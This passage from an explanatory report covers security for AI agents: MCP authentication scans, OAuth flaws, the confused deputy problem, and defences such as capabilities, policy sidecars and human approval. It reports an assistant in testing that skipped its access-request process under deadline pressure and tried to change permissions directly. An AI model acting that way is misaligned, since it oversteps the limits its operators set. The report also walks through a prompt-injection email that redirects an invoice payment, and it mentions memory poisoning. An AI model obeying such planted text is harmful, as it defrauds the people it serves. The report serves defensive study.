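Two smaller studies also contacted live servers. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) collected addresses from eleven sources in July 2026, confirmed 640 servers and tested 414 of them for vulnerabilities. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) tried 179 servers listed in two public directories and reached 76. The paper appeared in September 2026, but Sohail dates the measurements to June 2025.

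| Study | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skverer | README files from 5,205 GitHub projects | 53% static keys, 8.5% OAuth, 26.4% unknown |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers found by internet search | 40.55% no authentication, 30.45% OAuth, 29% static keys |
| Padilla | 414 live servers tested for vulnerabilities | 91.8% without OAuth |
| Sohail | 76 live servers from two directories | 82.9% required authentication |

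The first two rows describe different connections, so they don't show OAuth rising from 8.5 to 30 percent. Padilla's 91.8 percent is the share of servers without OAuth, some of which may still require an API key, so it doesn't mean that nine in ten servers were open to everyone. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55 percent, the share with static keys or no authentication. Padilla tested as an outsider without credentials, and servers that reject such callers leave little to test, so open servers may be overrepresented among the 414.

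The population of servers also changes quickly. Of 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one run, 41.6 percent had disappeared three days later. Many may have been experiments, which would fit Zhou and colleagues' finding that, in a random sample of servers without authentication, most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. The exposed customer database was an exception, so 40.55 percent is a poor estimate of how many companies leave real data unprotected.

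Sohail's figure is much higher because most of the servers reached were on Smithery, which by default requires a login for the servers it hosts. Of the 56 Smithery servers, 53 required authentication, compared with 10 of the 20 hosted elsewhere. This suggests that a hosting company's defaults can matter more than individual developers' choices, although Sohail acknowledges that careful developers may prefer such platforms.

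The same login also keeps researchers out, so Sohail could inspect the tools on only seven servers for hidden malicious instructions, and found none. This kind of scan would also have scored Smithery well and missed the Fly.io token, because it tests how clients get in, not which credentials the hosting company left on its build machine.

### Flaws in OAuth logins

A server that uses OAuth can still fail to check who is asking for access. Many MCP servers let new clients register themselves automatically, because they often have to accept clients their operators don't know. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 such servers and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Flaws in client registration affected 96.6 percent of the servers.

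An attacker could register a client called "invoice agent" and give his own web address as the destination for login results. He sends Alice a link to the real sign-in page. She signs in and approves, and the authorization server sends the one-time code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token. MCP's protection against stolen codes doesn't help, because it only checks that the client redeeming the code is the one that started the sign-in, and the attacker's client did both. The fault is in the identity layer, because the server let a stranger register under a familiar name with an address of his choice. Alice's password, the encryption and the code all worked properly.

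The finding that every server was flawed covers only 119 servers, about 5 percent of the 2,428 OAuth servers in the scan. Zhou and colleagues tested only servers that allowed automatic registration. They had to leave out 316 servers behind strict company access controls, which may have been better protected. They also stopped before touching real users' data, so the 325 flaws are weaknesses an attacker could use, not recorded thefts.

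### Keys in public files and logs

In its report on 2025, GitGuardian counted 24,008 different secrets in public MCP configuration files on GitHub and confirmed that 2,117 of them were valid. It partly blames popular setup guides, which often recommend putting API keys directly in these files. GitGuardian sells a product for this problem, but anyone can in principle repeat a search of public files. The count doesn't show what share of agents have leaked a key, because it leaves out private files and has no total to compare with.

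*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined 17,022 skills, packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do, and found credential leaks in 520, or 3.1 percent. Most involved carelessness rather than malice. The most common mistake, behind 73.5 percent of the vulnerability patterns, was printing a credential while debugging. In an ordinary program, that text might end up in a log that few people read, but agent software often adds a tool's printed output to the model's context, so anyone who can converse with the agent may be able to ask for the key. A company could therefore keep its keys out of the model's instructions, as Kasselman and colleagues require, and still expose them to the model by accident.

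Surveys could in principle cover private systems that scans can't reach, but the vendor-sponsored Cloud Security Alliance surveys record only what employees believe about their companies' credentials. Nobody checked the answers against the systems. In one survey, most respondents couldn't clearly tell agent activity from human activity, so they can't be very sure which credentials their agents use.

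### Which layer fails first

At Drift, Moltbook and Smithery, the exposure spread to other systems once an outsider could reach a place that stored credentials for them. An access control fault let the outsider in at Moltbook and Smithery, but nobody has publicly explained how the intruder got into Drift. The stored credentials were genuine, so other services would accept them without anyone having to break encryption or forge a signature. The customer database had a more basic failure, because its server didn't identify callers at all.

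The publicised cases support the idea that a fault in access control can undermine the layers below it. They also give companies a good reason to look for places where they store many credentials together. But a handful of publicised cases can't show which layer fails most often.

One reason is that some faults are easier to find. Wiz discovered the Moltbook fault within minutes by browsing the site, and Zhou and colleagues could detect a missing login remotely. An outsider can't see a forged certificate inside a company's network, and the company may not notice it either. Suppose companies suffer 100 thefts of stored tokens and 100 forged identities, and discover 60 of the thefts but only five of the forgeries. The public record would then contain 12 token thefts for every forgery, although the two were equally common.

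Whether an incident becomes public also depends on who has to be told. Salesloft could hardly keep the Drift theft secret when hundreds of customers needed to replace their tokens, but a company that loses only its own data may never publish anything. In 2026, AI developers also disclosed that agents had reached systems they weren't authorised to use. Security companies have a commercial interest in publishing the faults that their products address, and authors choose cases to suit an argument. For instance, Ganesan selected five incidents partly because each illustrated a different way to fail, so counting the causes in that list wouldn't show how often each occurs.

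The scans are better evidence of how common faults are, since researchers chose the servers before they knew which were faulty. But the scans mostly examine the login, and only on servers that an outsider can reach. They are unlikely to include an agent like Alice's, which works on a company's internal network with access to its payments service.

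## Why can an agent with valid credentials and permissions still do harm?

An agent can misuse its authority without anyone stealing a credential, forging a name or breaking an access rule. Ordinary programs did this long before AI agents existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, and security engineers still use the paper's title as the name for the problem.

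### The compiler and the billing file

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics about its use in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there. That directory also held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The customer did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

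Hardy argues that the code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody added the permission. Having the compiler reject certain file names wouldn't have solved the problem, because customers sometimes had good reasons to send output to another directory, and the billing file wasn't the only sensitive one. Tymshare's rules for opening a file grew so complicated that Hardy once counted fourteen "and"s and "or"s in them.

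Hardy writes that the compiler "serves two masters". It had the customer's authority for the debugging output and Tymshare's authority for the statistics, but no way to specify which one to use for a given file. Tymshare added a command for choosing between them, so a request to open the billing file on the customer's authority would fail. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and some authority had nothing to do with files.

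### A new bank account for invoice 4711

So far the invoice agent has only been able to read the supplier directory. Suppose the company now also lets it update suppliers' bank details, which saves Alice some typing when a supplier changes banks. The payments service looks up each approved supplier's account in the same directory.

A criminal takes over the supplier's mailbox and sends Alice invoice 4711. He adds a sentence saying that the supplier has a new bank account and that any software handling the invoice must update the record before paying. Then:

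1. Alice asks the agent to pay the invoice, and the agent finds the email.
2. The agent adds the email to the model's context, alongside Alice's request.
3. The model's next output is a call to change the supplier's account number. The program around the model adds the directory token and sends the call.
4. The directory accepts the change, because the agent has permission to make it.
5. The agent fetches the updated record and orders a payment of 3,200 dollars to the new account.
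6. The payments service finds the same account in the directory and pays.

This attack, called prompt injection, works because the model receives Alice's request and the criminal's sentence as parts of one text, and nothing forces it to treat only Alice's words as instructions. If the agent keeps notes between tasks, planted text may also end up in those notes and affect a payment weeks later. Researchers call this memory poisoning.

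Developers can instruct or train a model to ignore such text. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) objects that this leaves enforcement to the same model the attacker is trying to manipulate, and that researchers have repeatedly bypassed these defences.

### Four checks and no error

| Layer | What the services check | Result | What the check leaves out |
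|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Is the caller the registered invoice agent? | Yes | Who wrote the text that led to the request |
| Credentials | Does the caller hold the right key and valid tokens? | Yes | Why the agent used them |
| Channel | Did the order arrive as the agent sent it? | Yes | Whether the account number was already wrong |
| Access control | May the agent, acting for Alice, edit this record and pay this supplier 3,200 dollars? | Yes | Whether Alice wants the new account |

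In this case, all six premises of the payment proof are true, and so is its conclusion, because the company's rules permit the payment. With a forged certificate, a premise is false and the conclusion is wrong. The four layers establish who is making the request and what that principal may do, but not whose purpose the request serves, and the payments service has no field it could check to find out.

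The compiler and the agent failed in much the same way. An outsider supplied a name (of a file or a bank account), and a program with more authority than the outsider acted on it. Both failures began with an extra permission granted for convenience, but the agent is harder to fix. Tymshare's programmers knew which line of code wrote the debugging output and could have made it use the customer's authority. The invoice agent's program can't determine from the model's output whether Alice or the email prompted a particular call.

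An agent can also exceed its instructions when no attacker is involved. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a developer describes testing an assistant whose job was to file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and a deadline was close. The assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permissions directly.

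In NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the definition of a control incident covers significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary directed. (US agencies now use "super intelligence" for AI, under an executive order of September 2026.) The assistant's attempt might qualify, but the invoice payment wouldn't, because a criminal directed it. The payments log would contain a properly authorised request in either case, so an investigator would need the text that the model had read to tell the two apart.

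### Is identity the wrong basis for access control?

Tran and colleagues argue that traditional access control is a poor fit for agents because it is "fundamentally identity-centric". A system authenticates a principal, looks up its fixed permissions and approves any request within them. It has little information about why the request was made, how sensitive the data is, what the agent did earlier or who will receive the result. An agent can therefore stay within its permissions while collecting data it doesn't need or passing it to an unsuitable tool.

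The email attack supports that criticism, but the agent's permissions still determine how much the criminal can steal. Suppose, for illustration, that the company has 400 suppliers and pays 200 invoices a week, averaging 2,500 dollars. If the agent may edit every supplier's record, a single email could redirect as much as 500,000 dollars a week, including payments that other employees make by hand. Alice's 5,000-dollar limit hardly matters, because most of the payments are below it. If the agent may edit only the record of the supplier it is currently paying, the average loss falls to 1,250 dollars a week. If it can't edit records at all, the payments service rejects the unfamiliar account, and the criminal gets nothing by this route.

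Amazon's cloud division, AWS, also argues for narrow permissions, because agents work faster and at a larger scale than people, so excess privileges can have more unintended consequences. NIST gives the example of an agent with broad access that deletes an entire dataset while trying to reach its goal.

Tran and colleagues also rely on identity. In their design, each agent registers a role and a trust level, and a central system uses them to derive the agent's permissions. If the travel agent could register as the invoice agent, it would get the wrong permissions there too. Their argument therefore seems to support adding checks on top of the identity layer rather than doing without one.

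### Keeping credentials away from the model

Kasselman and colleagues' ban on giving credentials to the model stops an email from getting it to reveal the payment token. But the criminal in the example above didn't need the token, because the program attached the right one to each call the model produced. Kasselman and colleagues write that the ban also prevents the model from "using" credentials, which is true only in the sense that the model can't present a token itself. It can still choose the action for which the program presents one.

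The separation also fails if a user types a secret into the conversation. MCP's elicitation feature lets software ask the user for more information during a task. NIST warns that an agent may use it to request a password, which would let the agent impersonate the user. MCP's documentation advises against using elicitation for sensitive information, but a hurried employee may still answer such a request.

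### Permission for one task

A company can give the agent permission for a single action instead of a standing right to pay. The Biometric Update article describes how this might work for an employee called Emily, who asks an assistant for view access to a dashboard. The workflow finds the dashboard in a catalogue that lists only what she may discover, checks that she may request access, and shows her exactly what the agent will submit. When she confirms, it records the agent, her account, the dashboard and one permitted action. The permission expires if the agent doesn't use it, and the request system accepts it only once. If the agent retries the identical request, it gets the original tracking number. Emily must confirm again before the agent can request a different dashboard or a higher level of access.

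A rich authorization request for invoice 4711 would work similarly. An email the agent reads afterwards couldn't add permission to edit the directory, and any order for a different account would fail.

But if the agent takes the account number from the email before it requests permission, the permission will name the criminal's account. Like the amount, the number has to come from a record the agent can't edit. This arrangement also doesn't suit some tasks, because nobody knows at the start what permissions they will require. An agent investigating why a payment failed may need to consult three systems or ten, so it must either ask Alice for each new permission or get broader access from her at the start.

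### Capabilities

Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies an object and carries the right to use it. Tymshare's compiler would have held a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would have supplied another for the debugging output. He couldn't have supplied one for the billing file because he had no right to write to it. Typing that file's name would have had no effect, because the compiler wouldn't have needed file names.

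An invoice agent could work the same way. The purchasing system would give it a capability to pay invoice 4711, already tied to the supplier's verified account. The model would choose something like "pay item 1", and the program would look up the capability for that label. The account number in the email would be ordinary text with no authority, and the agent would have nowhere to enter it.

Tran and colleagues propose something similar for data. By default, an agent couldn't send anything to anyone. For each task, a trusted authority would issue capabilities that specify the destination, the kind of data and the purpose. The company could revoke these capabilities. They leave open how fine-grained the capabilities should be. One per supplier might be manageable, but one for every sentence an agent may send to a supplier probably wouldn't be.

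Capabilities limit what the agent can do, but the model still chooses which ones to use. If the agent holds capabilities for paying invoices 4711 and 4712, an email could lead it to pay 4712 before the goods have arrived. If it holds a capability for editing the supplier's record, the original attack works again.

Adding capabilities to existing systems also calls for caution, because Hardy reports that some systems that combined them with traditional mechanisms got more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages. He worked for Key Logic, which built a capability-based operating system, so he had an interest in recommending a complete switch to capabilities. However, Rajani, Garg and Rezk use a formal model in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* to prove that access control systems and capability systems are fundamentally different.

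### Fixed rules outside the model

A company can also check the agent's actions with software that the model doesn't control. In Tran and colleagues' design, a program called a sidecar runs alongside each agent and intercepts every tool call, message to another agent and request to an outside service. The sidecar allows the action, removes sensitive data from it, blocks it or refers it to a person. Its rules come from a central system that the agent can't access.

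Requests that a clear rule can settle go to a deterministic engine, which always gives the same answer to the same request. For example, a company could refuse any payment to an account that has been in the directory for less than seven days, unless someone in accounts has confirmed it. This rule would have stopped the payment for invoice 4711, however convincing the email was, because it relies on the date of the last change and not on what the email says.

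But somebody has to think of such a rule beforehand. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that fixed rules work well when the company knows its agents and workflows in advance, but they note that agents may start sub-agents and use new tools while running. They also want to catch an agent that sends a permitted recipient too much information, which is hard to express as a fixed rule.

Their sidecar therefore has a second engine, which considers the user's intent, the current task and the agent's recent actions. The central system specifies which models this engine may use. The authors admit that an attacker may be able to mislead the engine through the context the agent supplies, which brings back some of the original weakness. A company would do well to let this engine refuse actions that the fixed rules allow, but not approve actions they forbid.

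The sidecar covers only what the agent sends. Tran and colleagues consider incoming text much harder to filter, because a malicious sender can use channels that the sidecar can't inspect and can attach false information to a message. The criminal's email would therefore reach the model, and the company would have to catch the attack at the directory or the payments service.

### Tracking where the account number came from

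The payments service could make a better decision with information about where the account number came from. In information flow control, software attaches labels to data and checks them whenever the data moves. Tran and colleagues suggest a function that runs at every step and takes the sender, recipient, task and labels as input. It could, for instance, allow medical details to go to a health application but not to a restaurant-booking service.

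The same idea can protect against false data as well as leaks. The agent's program could label everything in the email "outside source", and the payments service could refuse any account number with that label. In the attack on invoice 4711, however, the agent copies the number into the directory and then reads it back. If the directory doesn't store the label with the number, the number then looks like the company's own data.

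The program also can't reliably tell which of the model's words came from where, because the model reads Alice's request and the email together and produces new text. The safest rule is to apply the "outside source" label to everything the model writes after reading the email. But the label would then also cover the amount and the invoice number, and the agent couldn't make any payment without help. A program can avoid this by keeping the account number out of the model's context and copying it directly from the verified record to the payment order.

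### What a useful test would measure

Tran and colleagues offer a reference design but report no measurements of it. Such designs can be tested in environments like AgentDojo, which they cite and which was built to evaluate prompt injection attacks and defences. Anyone testing such a design would need to report how often attacks succeed, how often the agent still completes legitimate tasks, and how much overhead the extra checks add.

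The attack success rate alone isn't enough to judge a defense. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 invoices a month, ten of which contain an injection, and four of those attacks succeed. If each one costs the company $3,200, it loses $12,800 a month. A strict set of rules stops all ten attacks but also blocks 8 percent of the 990 legitimate invoices, or about 79. If an employee needs 15 minutes to sort out each one, that takes about 20 hours a month. The company would probably accept that, but it might not if the rules blocked 40 percent of legitimate invoices, even though the attack success rate would still be zero.

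A defence that stops a set list of known injections in a test may do worse against an attacker who has studied it and can keep rewording the email. Fixed rules have an advantage here, because rewording an email doesn't change the date the agent edited a bank account.

### NIST's ten tenets

On 27 October 2026, NIST published ten principles for agent identity systems in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, more than 600 responses to the February concept paper by Booth and colleagues helped shape the principles.

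As Biometric Update summarises them, the tenets treat every agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. They require minimal, temporary and revocable access, and human involvement when the stakes rise. They also separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try, and require a record of its actions that it can't alter. Organisations are meant to apply them according to the risk of the transaction, the agent's surroundings, and the data and tools it can use.

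NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and that stopping a confused deputy requires combining delegation, least privilege, policy separation and deterministic access decisions. In the invoice example, each of these measures leaves a gap if the company relies on it alone.

| Measure | What it does against the email attack | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Applies both Alice's limits and the agent's | The agent pays the criminal 3,200 dollars, which is within both |
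| Least privilege | Removes the agent's right to edit bank details | The email persuades the agent to give itself that right, if it can change the policy |
| Policy separation | Keeps the agent from changing its own permissions | The existing permissions already include editing bank details |
| Deterministic decisions | Gives the same answer whatever the email says | A rule that is too broad approves the payment every time |

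With all four in place, the agent can't edit the directory or give itself permission to do so, and a fixed rule blocks payment to any account the directory doesn't list. The criminal would need another way to change the record. A dishonest supplier could still invoice for goods it never delivered and ask for payment to its usual account.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every tenet. For now the tenets are aims rather than a tested design. NIST plans to test them in demonstrations for companies and consumers, then publish a practice guide with example systems.

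### Human approval

If no rule can settle whether a payment serves Alice's purpose, the agent can ask her, but this works only if she answers herself. An agent that runs under her account on her laptop may be able to click the approval button, and the log would then record her consent. For risky requests, the developer in the Biometric Update article recommends requiring something the agent can't produce, such as a passkey tap or a biometric check that a live person is present. The record should also state what Alice saw, and her approval should cover only that.

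Frequent requests make a user's approval less reliable. NIST compares the problem to an attack on logins, in which a criminal who already has a password sends the victim one sign-in prompt after another until the victim accepts. An agent that asks too often can teach its user to accept prompts in the same way, even without an attacker. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that NIST's Ryan Galluzzo also warned against policies that cause "consent exhaustion" at a conference on authentication.

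Suppose Alice handles 40 invoices a day and the agent asks her to approve each of the three tool calls it makes per invoice. She gets 120 prompts, nearly all of them harmless. At ten seconds each, they take 20 minutes, and ten seconds isn't long enough to check a bank account. NIST mentions "flight plans" as a possible remedy, in which the user approves a series of actions in advance. Alice could approve "find invoice 4711, check it against the purchase order, pay the account on file" with a single prompt. Editing the supplier's record would fall outside the plan, so the agent couldn't do it under that approval, as long as software other than the model enforced the plan.

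The company could also limit prompts to changes of bank details, which might mean one or two a week. Alice probably doesn't know the supplier's account number by heart, so the prompt should show more than a name and a number. It should also show that the account is new and that the request came from an email, with both facts taken from the directory's own records instead of the model's summary. With so few prompts, she would have time to phone the supplier. She should use the phone number in the signed contract, since the criminal may have put his own in the email.

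## How does this compare with the security of human and service accounts?

Alice's approval protects the company only if Alice gave it, and the company's evidence for that is her login. Her login depends on earlier steps, much as an agent's certificate does. Companies built systems with these dependencies for people and ordinary software long before they had AI agents, so many of the faults described so far have earlier versions in those systems.

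### How Alice got her login

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set out how US agencies should identify the people who use their online services, and other organisations may adopt them. NIST spent almost four years on the current revision and received nearly 6,000 public comments. Applied to Alice, the sequence in NIST's *Digital Identity Model* goes like this:

1. Alice gives a credential service provider, which could be her employer, evidence such as a passport. The provider works out which person she claims to be, then checks the evidence and her details (identity proofing).
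2. The provider creates an account that distinguishes her from everyone else.
3. It registers one or more authenticators to the account, such as a security key.
4. When she signs in, a verifier checks that she controls one of those authenticators and that the account is still active.
5. The service opens a session with her and looks up what she may do.

Someone who passes step 1 with a forged passport gets a genuine account and security key, then passes every later check. A false registration entry in SPIRE has the same effect. The guidelines rate proofing, authentication and federation separately, with three levels for each, because a strong result in one doesn't make up for a weak result in another.

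An authentication factor is something a person knows, has or is. A PIN and a password together count as one factor, because Alice knows both, and a fingerprint counts only alongside a physical authenticator. This idea doesn't transfer well to the invoice agent, because its secrets are all data on a machine. A thief who stole the file containing its password would also get any second password stored there. The nearest equivalent to separate factors is a key in a security chip combined with attestation of the code that uses it.

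If the service belongs to another organisation, an identity provider can check Alice's authenticators and send the service a signed statement, called an assertion. At the highest assurance level, the federation volume of *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Richer and colleagues, 2025) also requires Alice to prove to the service that she controls a key or another authenticator, so a stolen assertion isn't enough to log in as her.

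The service usually keeps its own account for Alice, with her access rights, and that account has a separate life cycle. If she leaves her job and her employer closes only the central account, the local one may remain active. She could then still get in if the service offers another way to sign in.

None of this formally covers the invoice agent. The guidelines use "person" for natural persons only, and they don't explicitly address machine-to-machine authentication or access to programming interfaces on someone's behalf, which make up most of what the agent does. According to NIST's *Change Log*, the previous revision, from 2017, got its present title partly so that later revisions could include devices and machines. The 2025 revision still leaves them out.

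### Kerberos and its master key

Kerberos, which MIT developed in the 1980s for its campus network, has the same dependence in an older form. Windows networks still use it. A central server, the key distribution centre, shares a secret key with every user and every service. In outline:

1. Alice's computer asks the centre for a ticket. The centre returns a temporary key that only someone with her password can decrypt. It also returns a ticket containing her name and the same temporary key, encrypted with the centre's own master key.
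2. When Alice opens the payments program, her computer sends the ticket back, along with the current time encrypted under the temporary key.
3. The centre decrypts both and issues a second ticket, encrypted with the payments service's key, and a second temporary key.
4. Her computer presents the second ticket to the payments service with another encrypted timestamp.
5. The service decrypts the ticket, reads Alice's name and applies its access rule.

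The encrypted timestamp is a proof of possession, which DPoP added to OAuth tokens decades later.

In step 3, the centre accepts the ticket itself as evidence that Alice signed in. Someone who steals the master key can write a ticket for Alice, a director or an administrator, and the centre will exchange it for genuine service tickets. Security engineers call this forgery a golden ticket. Changing Alice's password doesn't help, because the thief never used it. On a Windows network, the company has to replace the master key twice, since the centre also accepts tickets made with the previous one. Someone who steals only the payments service's key can forge tickets only for that service.

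With signed tokens, services need only the issuer's public key, so a thief who breaks into the payments service can't use what he finds there to forge tokens. But theft of the issuer's private key is as dangerous as theft of the Kerberos master key. Temoshok and colleagues warn that a successful attack on an identity provider can spread to the services that rely on it, even from one government agency to another. The defences they list against forged assertions are a signature, an authenticated channel and an unguessable identifier. These stop outsiders, but a compromised provider can supply all three, so Temoshok and colleagues also want each service to monitor its accounts independently.

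### The Microsoft signing key

In 2023, hackers forged tokens for Microsoft's email service using a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, linked the hackers to China in its 2024 review of the intrusion. The hackers got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

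The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's token checks let it open business and government mailboxes too. Temoshok and colleagues suggest a similar separation, with a provider signing its highest-level assertions with separate keys and storing those keys more securely. The Microsoft case shows that the receiving service also has to check that each token was signed with a key meant for that kind of token.

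Microsoft had stopped replacing these signing keys by hand in 2021, after the process contributed to an outage, and hadn't automated it, so a seven-year-old key was still valid. By comparison, SPIRE's signing key lasts 24 hours by default. Neither Microsoft nor the board could establish how the hackers got Microsoft's key.

The State Department discovered the intrusion through an alert its security staff had written for unusual mailbox access. The alert used detailed logs that came only with a more expensive Microsoft licence. The forged tokens had passed Microsoft's checks, so staff could detect the intrusion only from how the accounts were being used.

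### From shared passwords to workload identity

Service accounts began as ordinary user accounts that programs used instead of people. An administrator would create an account such as "payments-batch", choose a password and put it in a script. The program couldn't answer a prompt on a phone, so nobody required a second factor. Changing the password could stop the nightly payments, so people often left it unchanged for years.

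| Arrangement | Where the secret is | What the service accepts as proof | What a thief can reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared password | In scripts, often on several machines | Knowledge of the password | The password, until somebody changes it |
| API key | In configuration files | Possession of the key | The key, until somebody replaces it |
| Cloud role | With the cloud platform, which gives the machine temporary credentials | Credentials issued to that machine | The temporary credentials, often for hours |
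| Workload identity | With the running program or a helper beside it | A key certified for that program | The private key, until the certificate expires |

Cloud roles removed the need for a stored password, but any program on the machine could often request the role's credentials. Workload identity, as in SPIFFE, limits the credentials to a particular program.

According to IDPro, OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake now also let customers' software authenticate with workload credentials instead of static API keys, so the invoice agent could call its model without a stored key. Jeff Lombardo, who wrote the IDPro piece, works at Amazon's cloud division and helped write the AIMS draft. He presents this as AIMS being adopted in real systems. But cloud providers offered this kind of federation before the draft existed, so its spread is better evidence that the parts of AIMS work than that AIMS influenced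 anyone.

### Zero trust

Many service accounts also relied on a firewall. If only machines inside the company could reach the payments service, its developers might not bother to authenticate callers. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020) rejects this reasoning because a request's network location alone doesn't prove who sent it. The company therefore has to protect every connection, including internal ones, and authenticate the caller before granting access.

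Zero trust removes the payments service's unstated assumption that anyone on the internal network is probably staff, and makes its security depend more on identity. A company that opened the service to the internet but kept the old shared password would be less secure than before. Zero trust doesn't require opening the service to the internet, since a firewall can remain as an additional barrier.

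The 2020 document discussed AI agents, but only those that help manage a company's security. It warned that an attacker might induce an agent to do something the attacker had no permission to do, which is another example of the confused deputy problem. It also noted that software may face a weaker login requirement than a person, such as needing only an API key where an administrator would need several authentication factors.

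The Coalition for Secure AI applies zero trust to agents by default. It argues that traditional systems suit agents badly because they authenticate a user once and then trust the whole session, while an agent's task and surroundings can change within minutes. The coalition wants policies to be based partly on the agent's current intent, for example through a token field set to "process_invoice". That field is less useful if the model fills it in, because an email that changes what the agent does can then change its declared intent too.

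### People, services and agents compared

| | Person | Ordinary service | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What anchors the identity? | Identity documents and the employer's records | The platform that runs the software, and a registration entry | The same as for a service, sometimes with a record of the approved model |
| How long does it last? | Usually years | Years for the service, sometimes minutes for one copy | Seconds to days for one copy, longer for the registered agent |
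| Who holds the secret? | The person, in memory or on a device | The program or the platform | The program around the model, but not the model |
| How predictable is the behaviour? | Varied, but at human speed | Mostly fixed by the code | Varies with the text the model reads |
| Who is accountable? | The person | The team that runs it | The team that runs it, and the user for what he or she delegated |
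| How does access end? | The employer closes the accounts and ends open sessions | The company deletes the registration and lets credentials expire | As for a service, and the company also cancels delegations and stops sub-agents |

The agent column is mostly the same as the service column. The differences are in what the agent does with its identity, and the older controls cover some of these differences better than others.

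### Instructions and data arrive together

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, compares an agent with an ordinary program. In an ordinary program, Alice clicks "pay" or fills in a form, which clearly records what she wanted. An agent may instead get a scanned invoice with a voice command, or a long email thread with an instruction on top, and has to work out what she has authorised.

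Accounts clerks face a similar problem, because criminals have long sent them emails with false bank details. The usual defences are to call a known number and to get a second employee's approval, and both work for agents with little change.

Databases were once widely vulnerable to a related attack, SQL injection, in which somebody typed a command into a form field and the program ran it. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation that developers can rely on, so the company has to limit the damage with other controls.

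South notes that some agents operate a browser or a whole computer through the screen, which bypasses the controls on programming interfaces. As with the approval button, the log may then show a click that Alice never made.

### One name, many behaviours

A nightly payments program might make three kinds of call in a fixed order, so the company can list them and block everything else. IDPro points out that an agent has no fixed set of actions, because it chooses its tools and their order while it runs. With 20 tools and ten calls per task, there are 20¹⁰ possible sequences, or about 10 trillion. Nobody can test them all, and a rule allowing only the tested sequences would block much of the agent's useful work.

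Controls on individual actions work for agents as they do for human and service accounts. The payments service can apply a 5,000-dollar limit without predicting what the agent will do next. Monitoring for unusual behaviour needs to change, because an agent may behave differently from yesterday if Alice gives it a different task. The company would have to compare the agent's actions with its task as well as its history.

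Agents can be contained in much the same way as services. In its post on agent identity, NIST recommends running a local agent inside a hardened harness, which is software that restricts what the agent can do, or in a sandbox such as a tightly controlled container. For example, the company could let the invoice agent's container reach only the mailbox, the supplier directory and the payments service. The agent could then try millions of sequences of calls, but only to those three systems.

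### Authority from a user and an agent

Delegation is also older than AI agents. A human assistant may have permission to send email for a director, and OAuth lets programs act for users. South considers OAuth adequate when an agent works inside one organisation while its user is present. It is less suitable when the agent works while the user is away, crosses into another organisation or serves several people at once.

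An agent that serves several people is the hardest case. Suppose the finance team adds the invoice agent to a group chat. Alice may pay up to 5,000 dollars, her manager may pay up to 20,000, and an intern may pay nothing. If the agent uses the lowest limit in the group, it can't pay anything for anyone, while the highest limit would let the intern spend 20,000. Using the limit of whoever wrote the latest message works better, but when the manager writes "go ahead and pay", the agent could send the money to a bank account the intern posted an hour earlier. According to South, no popular protocol supports shared agents. Until one does, the company can restrict payment requests to private conversations with the agent.

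Approval in the middle of a task needs a smaller change. An existing standard, CIBA, lets a program ask a user for approval on another device, but the program has to start the process. The invoice agent may not know that a payment needs approval until the payments service refuses it. IDPro describes a proposed extension in which the payments service starts the process instead, by issuing a signed challenge for one operation. The agent passes the challenge to a client program, which presents it to the authorization server. The server gets Alice's approval and issues a token for that transaction only. The agent can't secretly change what it is asking her to approve, provided the authorization server checks the signature and shows her the signed details.

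### Copies that appear and vanish

This difference needs the least new work of the four, because cloud software already starts and stops constantly, and workload identity systems automatically issue credentials to each copy.

Controls designed for employees work poorly for AI agents. For example, many companies check every few months who still needs access. If a company starts 1,000 copies of its agents a day, it will have started about 90,000 by the end of a quarter, and nearly all will have stopped running before anyone reviews them. Reviewers should instead check the registration entries and delegation rules, since a few dozen of these might cover all the copies.

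Notices about lost access need some adaptation for workloads. The Shared Signals Framework was developed around human accounts, with events such as a disabled login. IDPro mentions a draft called WISE that would add events for workloads, including replaced credentials, withdrawn trust and changes in a machine's condition.

### Do agents need a new kind of identity?

Lombardo says in the IDPro article that an agent is a workload and, like a payments program, needs an identifier, a credential and permission to use other systems. The AIMS draft defines no new protocol. It identifies where existing standards fall short and leaves those gaps to separate proposals. But Lombardo accepts that agents carry different risks, and compares an agent with poorly restricted credentials to "a privileged insider with no audit trail".

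The Coalition for Secure AI wants companies to treat agents as distinct from both human users and traditional service accounts, but warns against building a separate identity system for them. It recommends keeping the existing directories, certificates and OAuth servers, and extending their records to include delegation chains and facts about the agent, such as its model and tools. For a simple agent that answers common questions, the coalition accepts a short-lived, narrowly limited service account. It places the invoice agent at the fourth of six levels of autonomy, where much stricter controls apply.

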